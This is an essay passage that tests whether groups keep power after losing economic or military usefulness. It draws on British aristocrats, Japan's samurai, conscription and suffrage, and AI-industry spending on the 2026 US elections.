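Davidson expects AI's human owners to keep their power even if human work loses its value. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubts that owning capital would be enough and, like Duvenaud, compares these owners to the aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government, yet they lost their dominance, often peacefully.

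One reason he gives is that the most valuable form of capital changed. Land gave a safe but limited return, while the profits from a successful factory could pay for a second and then a third. Industrialists who began with very little could grow richer than families who had owned land for centuries.

Aristocrats could have sold land and invested in industry, but they would have had to choose the right industries. They could not buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders had never heard of. Many of these firms also grew by reinvesting their own profits, so they had little need for an aristocrat's money. Millidge thinks modern investors have the same difficulty. A fund that tracks large listed companies will miss a new company during its years of fastest growth.

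Landowners also found it harder to judge how much rent to charge industrial tenants. They knew roughly how much wheat a field would produce, so they could set a rent that took most of a farmer's surplus. But they knew much less about what a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so its owner could keep more of the profit.

Millidge's last economic argument concerns dilution, the shrinking of an owner's share as other people's wealth grows. Suppose the original owners begin with everything. In each round of growth they keep 99% of the new value that their capital produces, and newcomers obtain the remaining 1% and reinvest it. If the original owners' share falls by 1% of its current size in every round, then after n rounds they own

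0.99ⁿ

of the economy. After 100 rounds this is about 0.37, or 37%. Millidge thinks that incumbents really capture far less than 99%, and probably less than half.

The calculation relies on the strong assumption that each round creates so much new wealth that wealth from earlier rounds becomes negligible. If the economy only doubled in each round, half of all wealth would be old wealth, which the original owners would keep in full, so their share would fall more slowly.

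| New value kept by the original owners | Their share after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 100 rounds if the economy only doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 8% |
| 50% | 0.1% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

In the calculation, wealth also flows only from the original owners to newcomers. But the original owners can buy shares in new companies, lend to them, rent them land or marry into their founders' families. If each group lost 1% of its share to the other in each round, the original owners' share would settle at half instead of approaching zero. The length of a round is also unspecified. A hundred rounds would take a century if each lasted a year, but 2,500 years if each lasted a generation.

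Another weakness of the comparison is that aristocrats did not own the engineers and managers who built the new industries, and those people could keep much of what they earned. AI's owners might own the systems that run new companies and invent new products. If those systems faithfully served their owners, other people would have less opportunity to gain wealth. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest if AI systems can act independently and accumulate their own property, but he wants to prevent such systems from being created.

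### The families that stayed rich

Aristocrats sometimes owned the new forms of capital. English landowners generally owned the coal under their fields, and some of them built docks and canals to transport it. The second Marquess of Bute built Cardiff's first large dock, which opened in 1839. The Grosvenor family acquired marshy farmland outside London through a marriage in 1677. The land later became Mayfair and Belgravia, and the family is still among the richest in Britain.

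David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) argues that the aristocracy's serious decline began only in the 1880s and was uneven. Some families sold land and bought shares, married American heiresses, or lent their titles to company boards. By 1896 about a quarter of peers were company directors. Others went bankrupt or sold their houses. Cannadine still considers the decline real, because the survivors increasingly lived as rich individuals rather than as a ruling class.

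Studies of surnames suggest that family wealth lasts a long time. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins followed people with rare surnames through English probate records from 1858 to 2012 and found that family wealth was still correlated after five generations. They estimated that about 70% to 75% of a family's advantage or disadvantage in wealth, measured on a logarithmic scale, passed to each new generation. At that rate, a family 100 times richer than average would still be two or three times richer after five generations. The study covers rich families of every kind, including merchants and bankers, so it cannot show whether aristocrats did better or worse than other wealthy people.

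Having two or three times the average wealth does not give a family control of a government, and neither does high office. Winston Churchill was a duke's grandson, and Alec Douglas-Home gave up an earldom to sit in the Commons as prime minister in 1963, but each led a party that needed millions of votes from people who owned no land. In 1999 Parliament removed all but 92 of the hereditary members of the House of Lords.

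The survival of rich families is therefore evidence against Millidge's arithmetic more than against his conclusion about power. Many landowners were still extremely wealthy when the Parliament Act passed, before the great land sales. They lost control of taxation first, and their wealth then became easier to tax. Like the planters' families, many of them kept or recovered a high social position, but unlike the planters, they did not regain political control.

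### Whether workers gained because industry needed them

The aristocracy's decline would not by itself have made ordinary people more powerful. Much of the power it lost in 1832 and 1846 went to manufacturers and other property owners, who could have ruled in its place for their own benefit. If newer AI companies overtook today's richest families, citizens might also gain nothing.

Workers eventually gained, partly because industry needed them. Factories brought them together in towns, where they could organise and strike, and urban workers got the vote 17 years before most farm labourers. But industry had needed workers for decades by then, and this gave them bargaining power only after they were free to use it. Until 1824 the law banned trade unions, and real wages grew slowly until about the 1830s, while factories were hiring in large numbers.

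It is harder to explain in this way why farm labourers got the vote. They won it in 1884, when imported grain was ruining wheat farmers and agriculture needed fewer workers each year. They were less useful to landowners than they had been in 1830, when soldiers put down their revolt. Some could leave for the towns or emigrate, so they still had some bargaining power. But the Liberals also had a reason to give them the vote, because they expected labourers to vote against Conservative landowners, and in 1885 many did. In a country where elections already decided who governed, rivalry between parties could therefore extend rights to people whose work was losing value.

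## Military service and political power: Japan's samurai and the mass armies

British landowners took more than a century to lose control of their government, but Japan's samurai, a class of hereditary warriors, lost their incomes and their monopoly on arms within ten years of 1868. A new government had found that it could manage without them, and farmers' sons replaced them in the army. In Europe and North America, serving in mass armies may have helped ordinary men win the vote. Most rich democracies later ended conscription, but their citizens kept their political rights after losing this military role.

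### How the samurai lost their stipends

From 1603 to 1868 the Tokugawa shoguns, a family of military rulers, governed Japan through about 260 regional lords. Each lord kept samurai and paid each samurai household a hereditary stipend, usually in rice. Samurai and their families made up about 6% of the population. Japan was at peace for most of this time, so few samurai ever fought. They collected taxes, kept records and guarded castles, though many had little to do. The stipends survived two centuries of peace because the samurai were still the lords' main armed force and administrators.

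In 1868 samurai from a few south-western domains overthrew the shogun in the emperor's name. Three years later the new government abolished the domains and took over paying the samurai's stipends, which made up about 30% of its spending even after earlier cuts.

The conscription law of January 1873 made men liable for three years' service from the age of 20. Its main author, Yamagata Aritomo, was a low-ranking samurai who had led mixed units of samurai and commoners in the 1860s, and he knew that farmers with rifles could win battles. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) dates universal conscription in Japan from this law, though at first the law exempted heads of households, their heirs and anyone who could pay 270 yen. Many farmers hated conscription, and some rioted against what they called a blood tax.

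In 1876 the government banned samurai from wearing swords in public and made them exchange their stipends for interest-bearing bonds. People with smaller stipends got better terms.

| Annual stipend | Value of the bond | Interest rate | Interest as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 yen or more | 5 to 7.5 years' stipend | 5% | 25–38% |
| 100 to 1,000 yen | 7.75 to 11 years' stipend | 6% | 47–66% |
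| Under 100 yen | 11.5 to 14 years' stipend | 7% | 81–98% |

The former lords lost most of their annual income, but their bonds were worth about 60,000 yen on average, enough to buy large holdings in the new banks and railways. Most samurai were in the bottom group. They lost little on paper, but their average bond was worth only about 415 yen and paid 29 yen a year, much less than a labourer in Tokyo could earn. The government then printed money to pay for a civil war, and the price of rice roughly doubled by 1880. A stipend in rice would have kept its value, but the interest on the bonds was fixed. Many families sold their bonds to pay for food or to start businesses that failed.

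The civil war began in February 1877, when Saigō Takamori led thousands of samurai out of Satsuma, in the far south-west. Saigō had helped overthrow the shogun and had commanded the government's new army. A garrison made up largely of conscripts held Kumamoto Castle against him for about seven weeks, until reinforcements arrived. The government also recruited former samurai from other regions for close fighting, but the conscripts fought well enough to show that the state no longer depended on a warrior class. Saigō died in September, and the samurai never rebelled on this scale again.

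The stipends were the government's concession, and their cost is C in the earlier inequality. Conscription lowered both D, what the government would lose if the samurai refused to serve, and p, the samurai's chance of winning a revolt. The government introduced conscription three years before it abolished the stipends, so it had an army that could defeat the samurai by the time most of them had a reason to rebel.

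### Which samurai kept their influence

The leaders who abolished the stipends were mostly samurai themselves, and they prospered. Yamagata became prime minister twice. Former samurai filled most of the senior posts in the new bureaucracy, army and navy, and many others became teachers or police officers. They could read and had administrative experience, and the new state urgently needed people with those skills.

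A smaller number succeeded in business. Iwasaki Yatarō, whose family had held a low samurai rank, founded Mitsubishi and made large profits by shipping the government's troops and supplies in 1877. Samurai from domains on the losing side in 1868 had fewer connections in Tokyo, and those who relied on their government bonds fared worst. "Samurai business methods" became a joke about people who lost their savings in trade. From 1879 the government lent money to former samurai to clear farmland or produce silk, but many of these projects failed too.

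The stipends are an unfavourable precedent for people who hope to live on payments from a state that does not need them. Samurai families had received stipends for generations and regarded them as a right, but this did not protect the payments once the government could do without samurai service. However, the samurai were in an unusually weak political position. Japan had no elected parliament until 1890, and few people outside the class had reason to defend payments funded largely by taxes on farmers. Pensioners in a democracy have votes and working relatives, and a dividend paid to every citizen would have even more defenders.

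The samurai who prospered did so by becoming useful in other ways, since the state needed fewer swordsmen but more clerks, officers and engineers. If AI could also do those jobs, people who lost one role would find it much harder to move into another.

### How railways made mass armies possible

Before railways, generals could not feed a very large army in one place for long. Food and ammunition had to travel by wagon, so most armies took food from the surrounding land. Napoleon moved his armies quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed still.

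Onorato and colleagues collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, covering 443 country-years of war. The average wartime army had about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth and 480,000 in the nineteenth, but armies mostly grew in line with population. Great powers at war had between 1.6% and 1.8% of their people under arms in each of these centuries, and 3.4% in the twentieth.

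They tested whether armies grew after 1859, when France became the first country to make major military use of railways. Wartime armies were about two million men larger after that year, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when guided missiles were becoming effective, that share fell by 2.0 points, almost back to its level before 1859. They found no comparable jump after the French Revolution, although historians often credit it with inventing the mass army. Revolutionary France had 2.7% of its people under arms in 1794, compared with more than 15% in the First World War.

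Something else could have changed in 1859, so the study also used the length of each country's railways. Each extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Governments might have built railways because they wanted large armies, but other research suggests that states expecting war tended to take control of existing railways rather than build new ones. Britain provides another check, because railways could supply its army but did little for its navy. Between 1813 and 1917, its navy grew by a little over 150% and its army by 1,231%.

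The evidence that missiles ended the mass army is weaker. The association disappears if the two world wars are left out, and Onorato and colleagues found no significant link between acquiring cruise missiles and abandoning conscription. Nuclear weapons arrived at about the same time, and few great powers fought major wars after 1970.

Railways also changed which people governments needed as soldiers. Earlier recruiters had relied heavily on the poor and on foreigners, and several states let richer men pay someone else to serve. An army of millions had to include the middle classes as well. Longer railway networks were associated with universal conscription, but not with conscription in general.

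### Why soldiers might receive the vote

A government can force a man into uniform, but it is much harder to make him fight well. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, build a theory of the franchise on this problem. In their model an elite needs its citizens to fight hard, but officers catch only some of the soldiers who hold back. Those who are caught lose any future benefits from the state. In slightly simplified form, a soldier makes the effort if

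βsB ≥ e

Here e is the burden of fighting hard, s is the chance that officers will catch him if he doesn't, and B is the value of the benefits he would then lose. β is again the weight people give to the next period. If e is 9, s is 0.5 and β is 0.9, the benefits must be worth at least 20 for him to fight hard. Britain did something similar in 1918, when the law that gave nearly all men the vote took it away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

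The elite could promise pensions instead of votes, but soldiers, like the protesters in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, might not trust it to keep paying once the danger had passed. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that what the elite offers depends on how much it would lose if defeated. If it would lose little, it offers nothing. If it would lose a great deal, it will always need willing soldiers, so they can trust it to keep paying their pensions. The elite extends the vote only when the potential loss is between these extremes, because it then wants its soldiers to fight hard but cannot convince them that it will keep paying.

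The elite has to keep its promise after the war because another war may soon follow. If it broke its word, nobody would fight hard for it again.

Ticchi and Vindigni use the theory to explain why Germany, with powerful neighbours on both sides, had the world's most comprehensive social insurance by 1900 but not a democratic government. Britain, which was safer because it was surrounded by sea, expanded its electorate from 8 million to 21 million in 1918. They suggest that Latin America, which avoided mass warfare in the twentieth century, had less reason to introduce either welfare or democracy.

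These examples are plausible, but they are weak tests of the theory because nobody measured the danger to each country independently of what happened there. Germany became a democracy only after losing the First World War, when its army was in revolt. Argentina's electoral reform of 1912 did not follow a mass war. Japan began conscripting men in 1873 and used conscripts to fight China and Russia, but did not give all men the vote until 1925.

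In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the connection between conscription and democracy across countries from 1817 onwards. In the 1,371 country-years when some men still lacked the vote, governments extended it to poorer men 47 times. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during wars. It had no such effect on votes for women, whom these countries rarely conscripted. The study also found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, and no sign that conscript armies protected democracies from coups.

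This pattern supports the idea that governments gave men the vote in return for fighting. If governments had mainly feared armed men coming home, extensions of the vote should have clustered after wars, and other democratic reforms should have followed too. But the study matched each extension to conditions one year earlier, so a reform in the first year of peace could count as a wartime one. With only 47 extensions, the wartime result must also rest on few cases.

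Peacetime conscription seems to give people much less bargaining power. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates introduced compulsory military service for male citizens in 2014, and neither gave them an elected government in return.

Von Knebel's emphasis on rulers' need for soldiers fits several reforms around the First World War much better than earlier ones. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without conscripting anyone for its army.

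### Taxes on the rich

*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass warfare also produced demands for higher taxes on the rich, to share the burden of war more fairly. The reasoning was that if the state took the sons of the poor to fight, it should at least tax the rich more. David Lloyd George used a version of this argument in 1914, when he said that with millions volunteering to risk their lives, men who could not volunteer would not begrudge a fair share of their possessions.

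Their research covered 20 countries over two centuries, according to Michigan Radio. In the countries that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%, as New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* reports. Juliana Londoño Vélez similarly found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served led to substantial tax increases on high incomes, according to her work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She credits war, not democracy, with progressive income taxation.

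But governments that fought these wars also needed money. Some owed more than 150% of GDP afterwards, and a politician looking for revenue in an unequal country may tax the rich simply because they have more money and fewer votes.

Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separated the two explanations by comparing constituencies within Britain. The whole country shared the war debt, but some constituencies lost many more men than others. He matched the home addresses of 839,626 dead servicemen to census records and estimated the share of conscripts who had died in each of the 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point in this death rate, the left-wing vote share was 0.47 points higher in elections between 1918 and 1935. He calculated that a death rate about three points higher would have given left-wing candidates another 91 seats in total across those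 elections.

Members of Parliament from constituencies with more deaths were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes. This was especially true of Conservatives, who usually opposed such taxes and so had little reason to support them except pressure from voters. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered as well.

Grief and resentment helped the left in some countries and the extreme right in others. A study of Italy also found more support for socialists in places that had lost more men, but in Germany the places with greater losses gave more votes to the extreme right. Mass armies gave ordinary people a strong claim on the state, but some people used that claim to support politicians who wanted to abolish elections.

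### What happened when conscription ended

If citizens have the vote because the state needs them as soldiers, the vote should have become less secure when that need declined. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973. France released its last conscripts in 2001, Sweden suspended conscription in 2010 and Germany did the same in 2011. None of these countries took the vote away from anyone on the grounds that they were no longer needed to fight.

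Several countries that ended conscription also widened the franchise. Britain lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after its last call-up. American campaigners argued during the Vietnam War that men old enough to fight were old enough to vote, and a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971. The draft ended two years later, but 18-year-olds can still vote.

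The top American tax rate has fallen from 91% in the early 1960s to 37% today, and Britain's top rate on earnings has fallen from 83% in the late 1970s to 45%. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage doubt that the old rates will return without another mass war, though they think voters might accept moderate increases if the state had favoured the rich in some other way.

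The end of conscription cannot fully explain these cuts. The American rate fell to 70% by 1965, while the draft was still in force. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and kept conscription until 2010, but cut its top rates sharply in 1991. Governments also worried that high rates discouraged work and investment, and that rich people would move their money abroad.

A simpler explanation for why the vote outlasted high taxes is that taxes are easier to reverse. A legislature can change a tax rate in its annual budget, and the people who gain from a cut will lobby hard for it. To take away the vote, a government would have to defy the people who can remove it from office, and often the courts as well. Every party would also lose some of its own supporters. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that an elite that has granted democracy can never take it back, so their model cannot explain why democracy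 lasted.

Women's suffrage in Britain is good evidence that a right can outlive the service that helped to win it. Women's war work strengthened the case for giving most women over 30 the vote in 1918. Most of the munitions jobs soon disappeared, but in 1928 Parliament gave women the vote on the same terms as men. India and independent Ireland have also kept universal suffrage without ever having conscription.

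But all these people remained useful to the state in other ways. A man who no longer had to spend two years in the army usually spent them earning wages and paying tax. Women took paid jobs in growing numbers. The end of conscription removed only the military part of D in the earlier inequality, and rising tax revenue from ordinary workers may have replaced much of it. Rich countries also spend a much larger share of their GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes than they did in 1960. Lower top tax rates therefore did not mean that most voters had lost influence over public money.

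Governments have also kept some of their power to draft citizens. American men must still register for a possible draft. Sweden began calling people up again in 2018, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers at the front despite heavy use of drones. A government that may need a mass army in ten years has some reason not to alienate the people who would serve in it. That reason would weaken if autonomous weapons could replace most soldiers.

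It is also possible that too little time has passed. The United States has had no draft for 53 years and Germany for only 15. Institutions can take longer than that to change, and a pessimist might see the fall in top tax rates as an early sign that votes are losing influence. But Southern states took the vote away from most Black voters within about 40 years of 1867, whereas Britain has gone more than 60 years without conscription and no serious party there proposes to restrict the vote to people who have served.

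The evidence since 1960 counts strongly against the idea that people lose a right as soon as the state no longer needs the service that won it. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if the state no longer needed their work or taxes either, because every country that gave up conscription still relied heavily on both. This is a better reason for caution than the short period the evidence covers.

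## The AI industry's money in the United States elections of 2026

Countries that ended conscription kept holding elections, so their citizens could still vote a government out. But voting gives citizens less power if a few wealthy donors have far more say than other people over who runs for office and what the winners do. Before the November 2026 US congressional elections, AI executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on candidates who would help decide how to regulate AI. The spending was mostly lawful, so it is a test of economic capture rather than corruption.

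### What campaign-finance law allows

American law limits how much people may give to a candidate, but not how much they may spend on their own to help one. In 2026 a person could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Companies could not give to candidates at all. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted limits on gifts because a large gift could be a disguised bribe. It struck down limits on independent spending, which supports a candidate without the candidate's involvement.

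In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court gave corporations and trade unions the same freedom, by five votes to four. The majority argued that independent spending does not lead to corruption, and that officials are not corrupt merely because a spender has gained influence over them or access to them. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court held that the government therefore had no reason to limit gifts to groups that only spend independently. These groups, which became known as super PACs (super political action committees), can take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions and spend all of it on advertisements, as long as they don't coordinate them with the candidate.

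An investor would therefore commit a crime by paying a senator $1 million for a vote, but the Constitution protects his right to give the same sum to a super PAC that supports senators who share his views.

Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a donor can be a non-profit group that does not have to name its own donors. Both of the main AI networks have such a group. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls for fuller disclosure, stricter tests of independence and an end to unlimited spending. Ending unlimited spending would require a constitutional amendment or a new Supreme Court ruling that overturns its earlier ones. Public funding of campaigns is a more modest remedy, because it gives candidates another source of money without restricting anyone's spending.

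### Who paid for the two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would support AI-friendly candidates from both parties. The group wants light federal rules that would override state laws on AI. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China.

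Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $50.1 million in contributions to the network's main committee for 2025. Half came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, and the filing credits that gift equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. The main committee passes most of its money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

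Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. It wants stricter safety rules and opposes overriding state laws unless adequate federal ones replace them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $40 million in two instalments to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action. That was half of the $80 million the group had raised, according to Scripps News, and the public does not know who gave most of the rest.

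Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the group from using its money on elections. This restriction has limited effect because a non-profit can spend one donor's money on public education and save other donors' money for campaigns. People at Anthropic also gave directly to the network's super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about $2.2 million from employees.

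The two networks disagree less than their competing ads suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They disagree most over whether federal law should override state law. Both also have donors with money at stake. Investors in AI companies could profit from light regulation, and critics suspect that Anthropic favours rules that would help its own business. For example, a new safety requirement might cost a small rival more than a company that already employs a large safety team. The filings cannot show how much of the giving came from conviction.

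A divided elite helped other people gain power in nineteenth-century Britain. The AI industry's divisions similarly gave voters a well-funded choice about safety rules, but less of a choice about sharing the profits. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reported that super PACs from both networks opposed progressive candidates in the state who wanted heavier regulation and higher taxes on the wealthy. In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger.

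### Advertisements that did not mention AI

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Money from Leading the Future paid for one ad that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for fighting Donald Trump's movement, and another that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also changed their tone about Trump depending on which voters they wanted to reach.

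Leading the Future copied this strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races, mostly on messages about issues that mattered to local voters. Its candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Fairshake spent $40 million helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry who led the Senate Banking Committee.

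AI's backers had good reason to campaign on issues other than AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A viewer who disagreed with Leading the Future about AI might still like a candidate who promised to lower the cost of living, but could not easily tell from a name like "American Mission" who was paying for the ads or what they wanted.

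### The contest over Alex Bores

The networks openly opposed each other in the 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents promptly. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

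Few of the attacks were about the RAISE Act. Some criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the immigration authorities, although one of Palantir's founders donated to Leading the Future. Public First's advertisements did discuss AI and presented the Act as a reason to elect him.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, a fellow assembly member. This was the industry's best-known victory, but it does not show that $8 million can decide an election, because the other side spent nearly twice as much. Being a target may even have helped him at first. Weigel (2025) noted in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had not been close to leading when the attacks began. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not elect an opponent of regulation.

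Defeating Bores may have been partly a way to frighten other politicians. Molly White, who runs a tracker of this spending, told NPR that one new member of Congress would probably have little effect on AI law. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she says a major aim was to send a message to candidates who might take a side on regulation. If the message worked, it would be hard to detect, because the main effect would be that politicians didn't introduce bills they otherwise would have.

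### Why the published totals differ

According to Bloomberg's post-election report, which NDTV Profit republished, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First spent more than $63 million. The FEC filings show much less spending on candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total in Bloomberg's report | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Spending on federal candidates in FEC filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
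| Part of that spent on Bores | $8.2 million, against him | $15.0 million, for him |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives the lower figure for Leading the Future, adding up what the group's committees reported spending for or against candidates. The main committee had paid out $52.2 million by 14 October, but $47 million of this went to other committees. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* explains that adding a transfer to what the recipient then spends would count the same money twice. The federal figure also leaves out state races, including more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida.

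The higher figure for Public First comes from the group itself. The lower one adds up the spending listed in two Transformer trackers, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which cover the network's Democratic and Republican arms. The two figures differ by almost $37 million. Public First gave some of that money to other committees, including $3 million to one supporting Scott Wiener in California, but nobody can account for the rest from public filings.

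News reports also disagree about how much Leading the Future received. Several say that donors gave it $125 million, but its main committee had reported receiving only about $76 million by mid-October. Part of the confusion probably arises because the filings list Andreessen Horowitz's gifts once under the firm and again under its founders. Adding all of these entries to the Brockmans' $25 million gives exactly $125 million. The network had also announced large commitments, and Brockman later dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

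Disclosure can also be incomplete at the other end. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

These two networks account for only part of the technology industry's political money. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections.

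### Why win rates show so little

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won (85%), as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, so its final number may differ slightly.

But many of Leading the Future's candidates would have won anyway. In spring 2026, for example, it supported Kevin Hern for the Senate in Oklahoma. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described him as the front-runner, and he already had Trump's endorsement in a heavily Republican state. Public First also spent about $800,000 on Hern, so both networks could count him as a success.

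Suppose that 40 of a group's 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning without the group's money, and the other eight each had a 30% chance. About 41 would win even if the money had no effect. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how the same candidates would have done without the money, which a list of winners doesn't show.

Leading the Future did badly in close races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that two of its committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future also supported Republicans who lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

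Research gives the AI industry a reason to prefer spending on primaries. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that contact from campaigns had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already favored a party. Campaigns could persuade people in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and many voters have barely heard of the candidates.

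### What donors get for their money

A donor may gain influence without changing the result of an election. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who had donated to campaigns. The organisation randomly varied whether it called them "local campaign donors" or "local constituents". When it called them donors, 12.5% of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% when it called them constituents.

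This is unusually good evidence that donors get access, because the people asking for meetings were otherwise alike, but it does not show that the meetings changed anyone's vote. A 2003 review by Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues found that in about three-quarters of earlier tests, campaign contributions either had no significant effect on how legislators voted or had the opposite effect from the one expected. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them.

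Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) examined whose wishes influence policy. It compared what the government did on 1,779 policy changes proposed between 1981 and 2002 with the wishes of middle-income people, people richer than 90% of the population, and interest groups. After accounting for the wishes of the other two groups, the study found that the views of middle-income people had almost no effect. The government adopted about 18% of the proposals that only a fifth of affluent people supported, but 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

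J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien replied in 2017 that rich and middle-income majorities had agreed on about nine-tenths of these proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, which makes it hard to call the United States an oligarchy based on these data. Gilens and Page answered that people do not have much power if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. The affluent group in their study consisted mostly of well-paid professionals, so it provides little evidence about the influence of a few dozen very large donors.

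The disagreement would matter more after widespread automation. If the middle class had lost its wages and the rich owned the machines, the two groups would probably disagree much more often about taxes and public spending. The middle class could then no longer rely on the rich to want the same policies.

### Lobbying and jobs in government

Some of the strongest evidence that political spending is profitable comes from lobbying over details. A 2004 law let American companies bring foreign profits home at a very low tax rate. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz estimated that companies that had lobbied for it saved $220 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that companies have the most influence over questions that few voters follow. A technical standard for testing AI models could be worth a great deal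 to a developer without ever becoming a campaign issue.

Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy disputes in Washington and found only a weak connection between each side's resources and the outcome. Defending existing policy was much easier than changing it, partly because opponents could stop a proposal at many points.

OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and Anthropic $720,000, compared with about $24 million for Meta. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million, less than half the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores. The lobbying figures leave out most advertising and the work of trade associations.

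Companies can also gain influence when people move between them and government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. In the other direction, Tarun Chhabra went from Joe Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. Governments need people who understand the technology, and most such people work in the industry. But an official who expects to return to the industry may be reluctant to make enemies there, and companies pay for connections as well as knowledge. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office.

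### The attempt to override state laws

One of the industry's main aims was to stop states from regulating AI, but it repeatedly failed to get this through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order could not itself repeal state laws, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. Leading the Future was still asking for a federal law when the country voted in November 2026.

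The 99 votes are good evidence against complete capture, since large technology companies had supported the measure and the president's party controlled the Senate. State officials from both parties and groups concerned about children's safety had opposed it.

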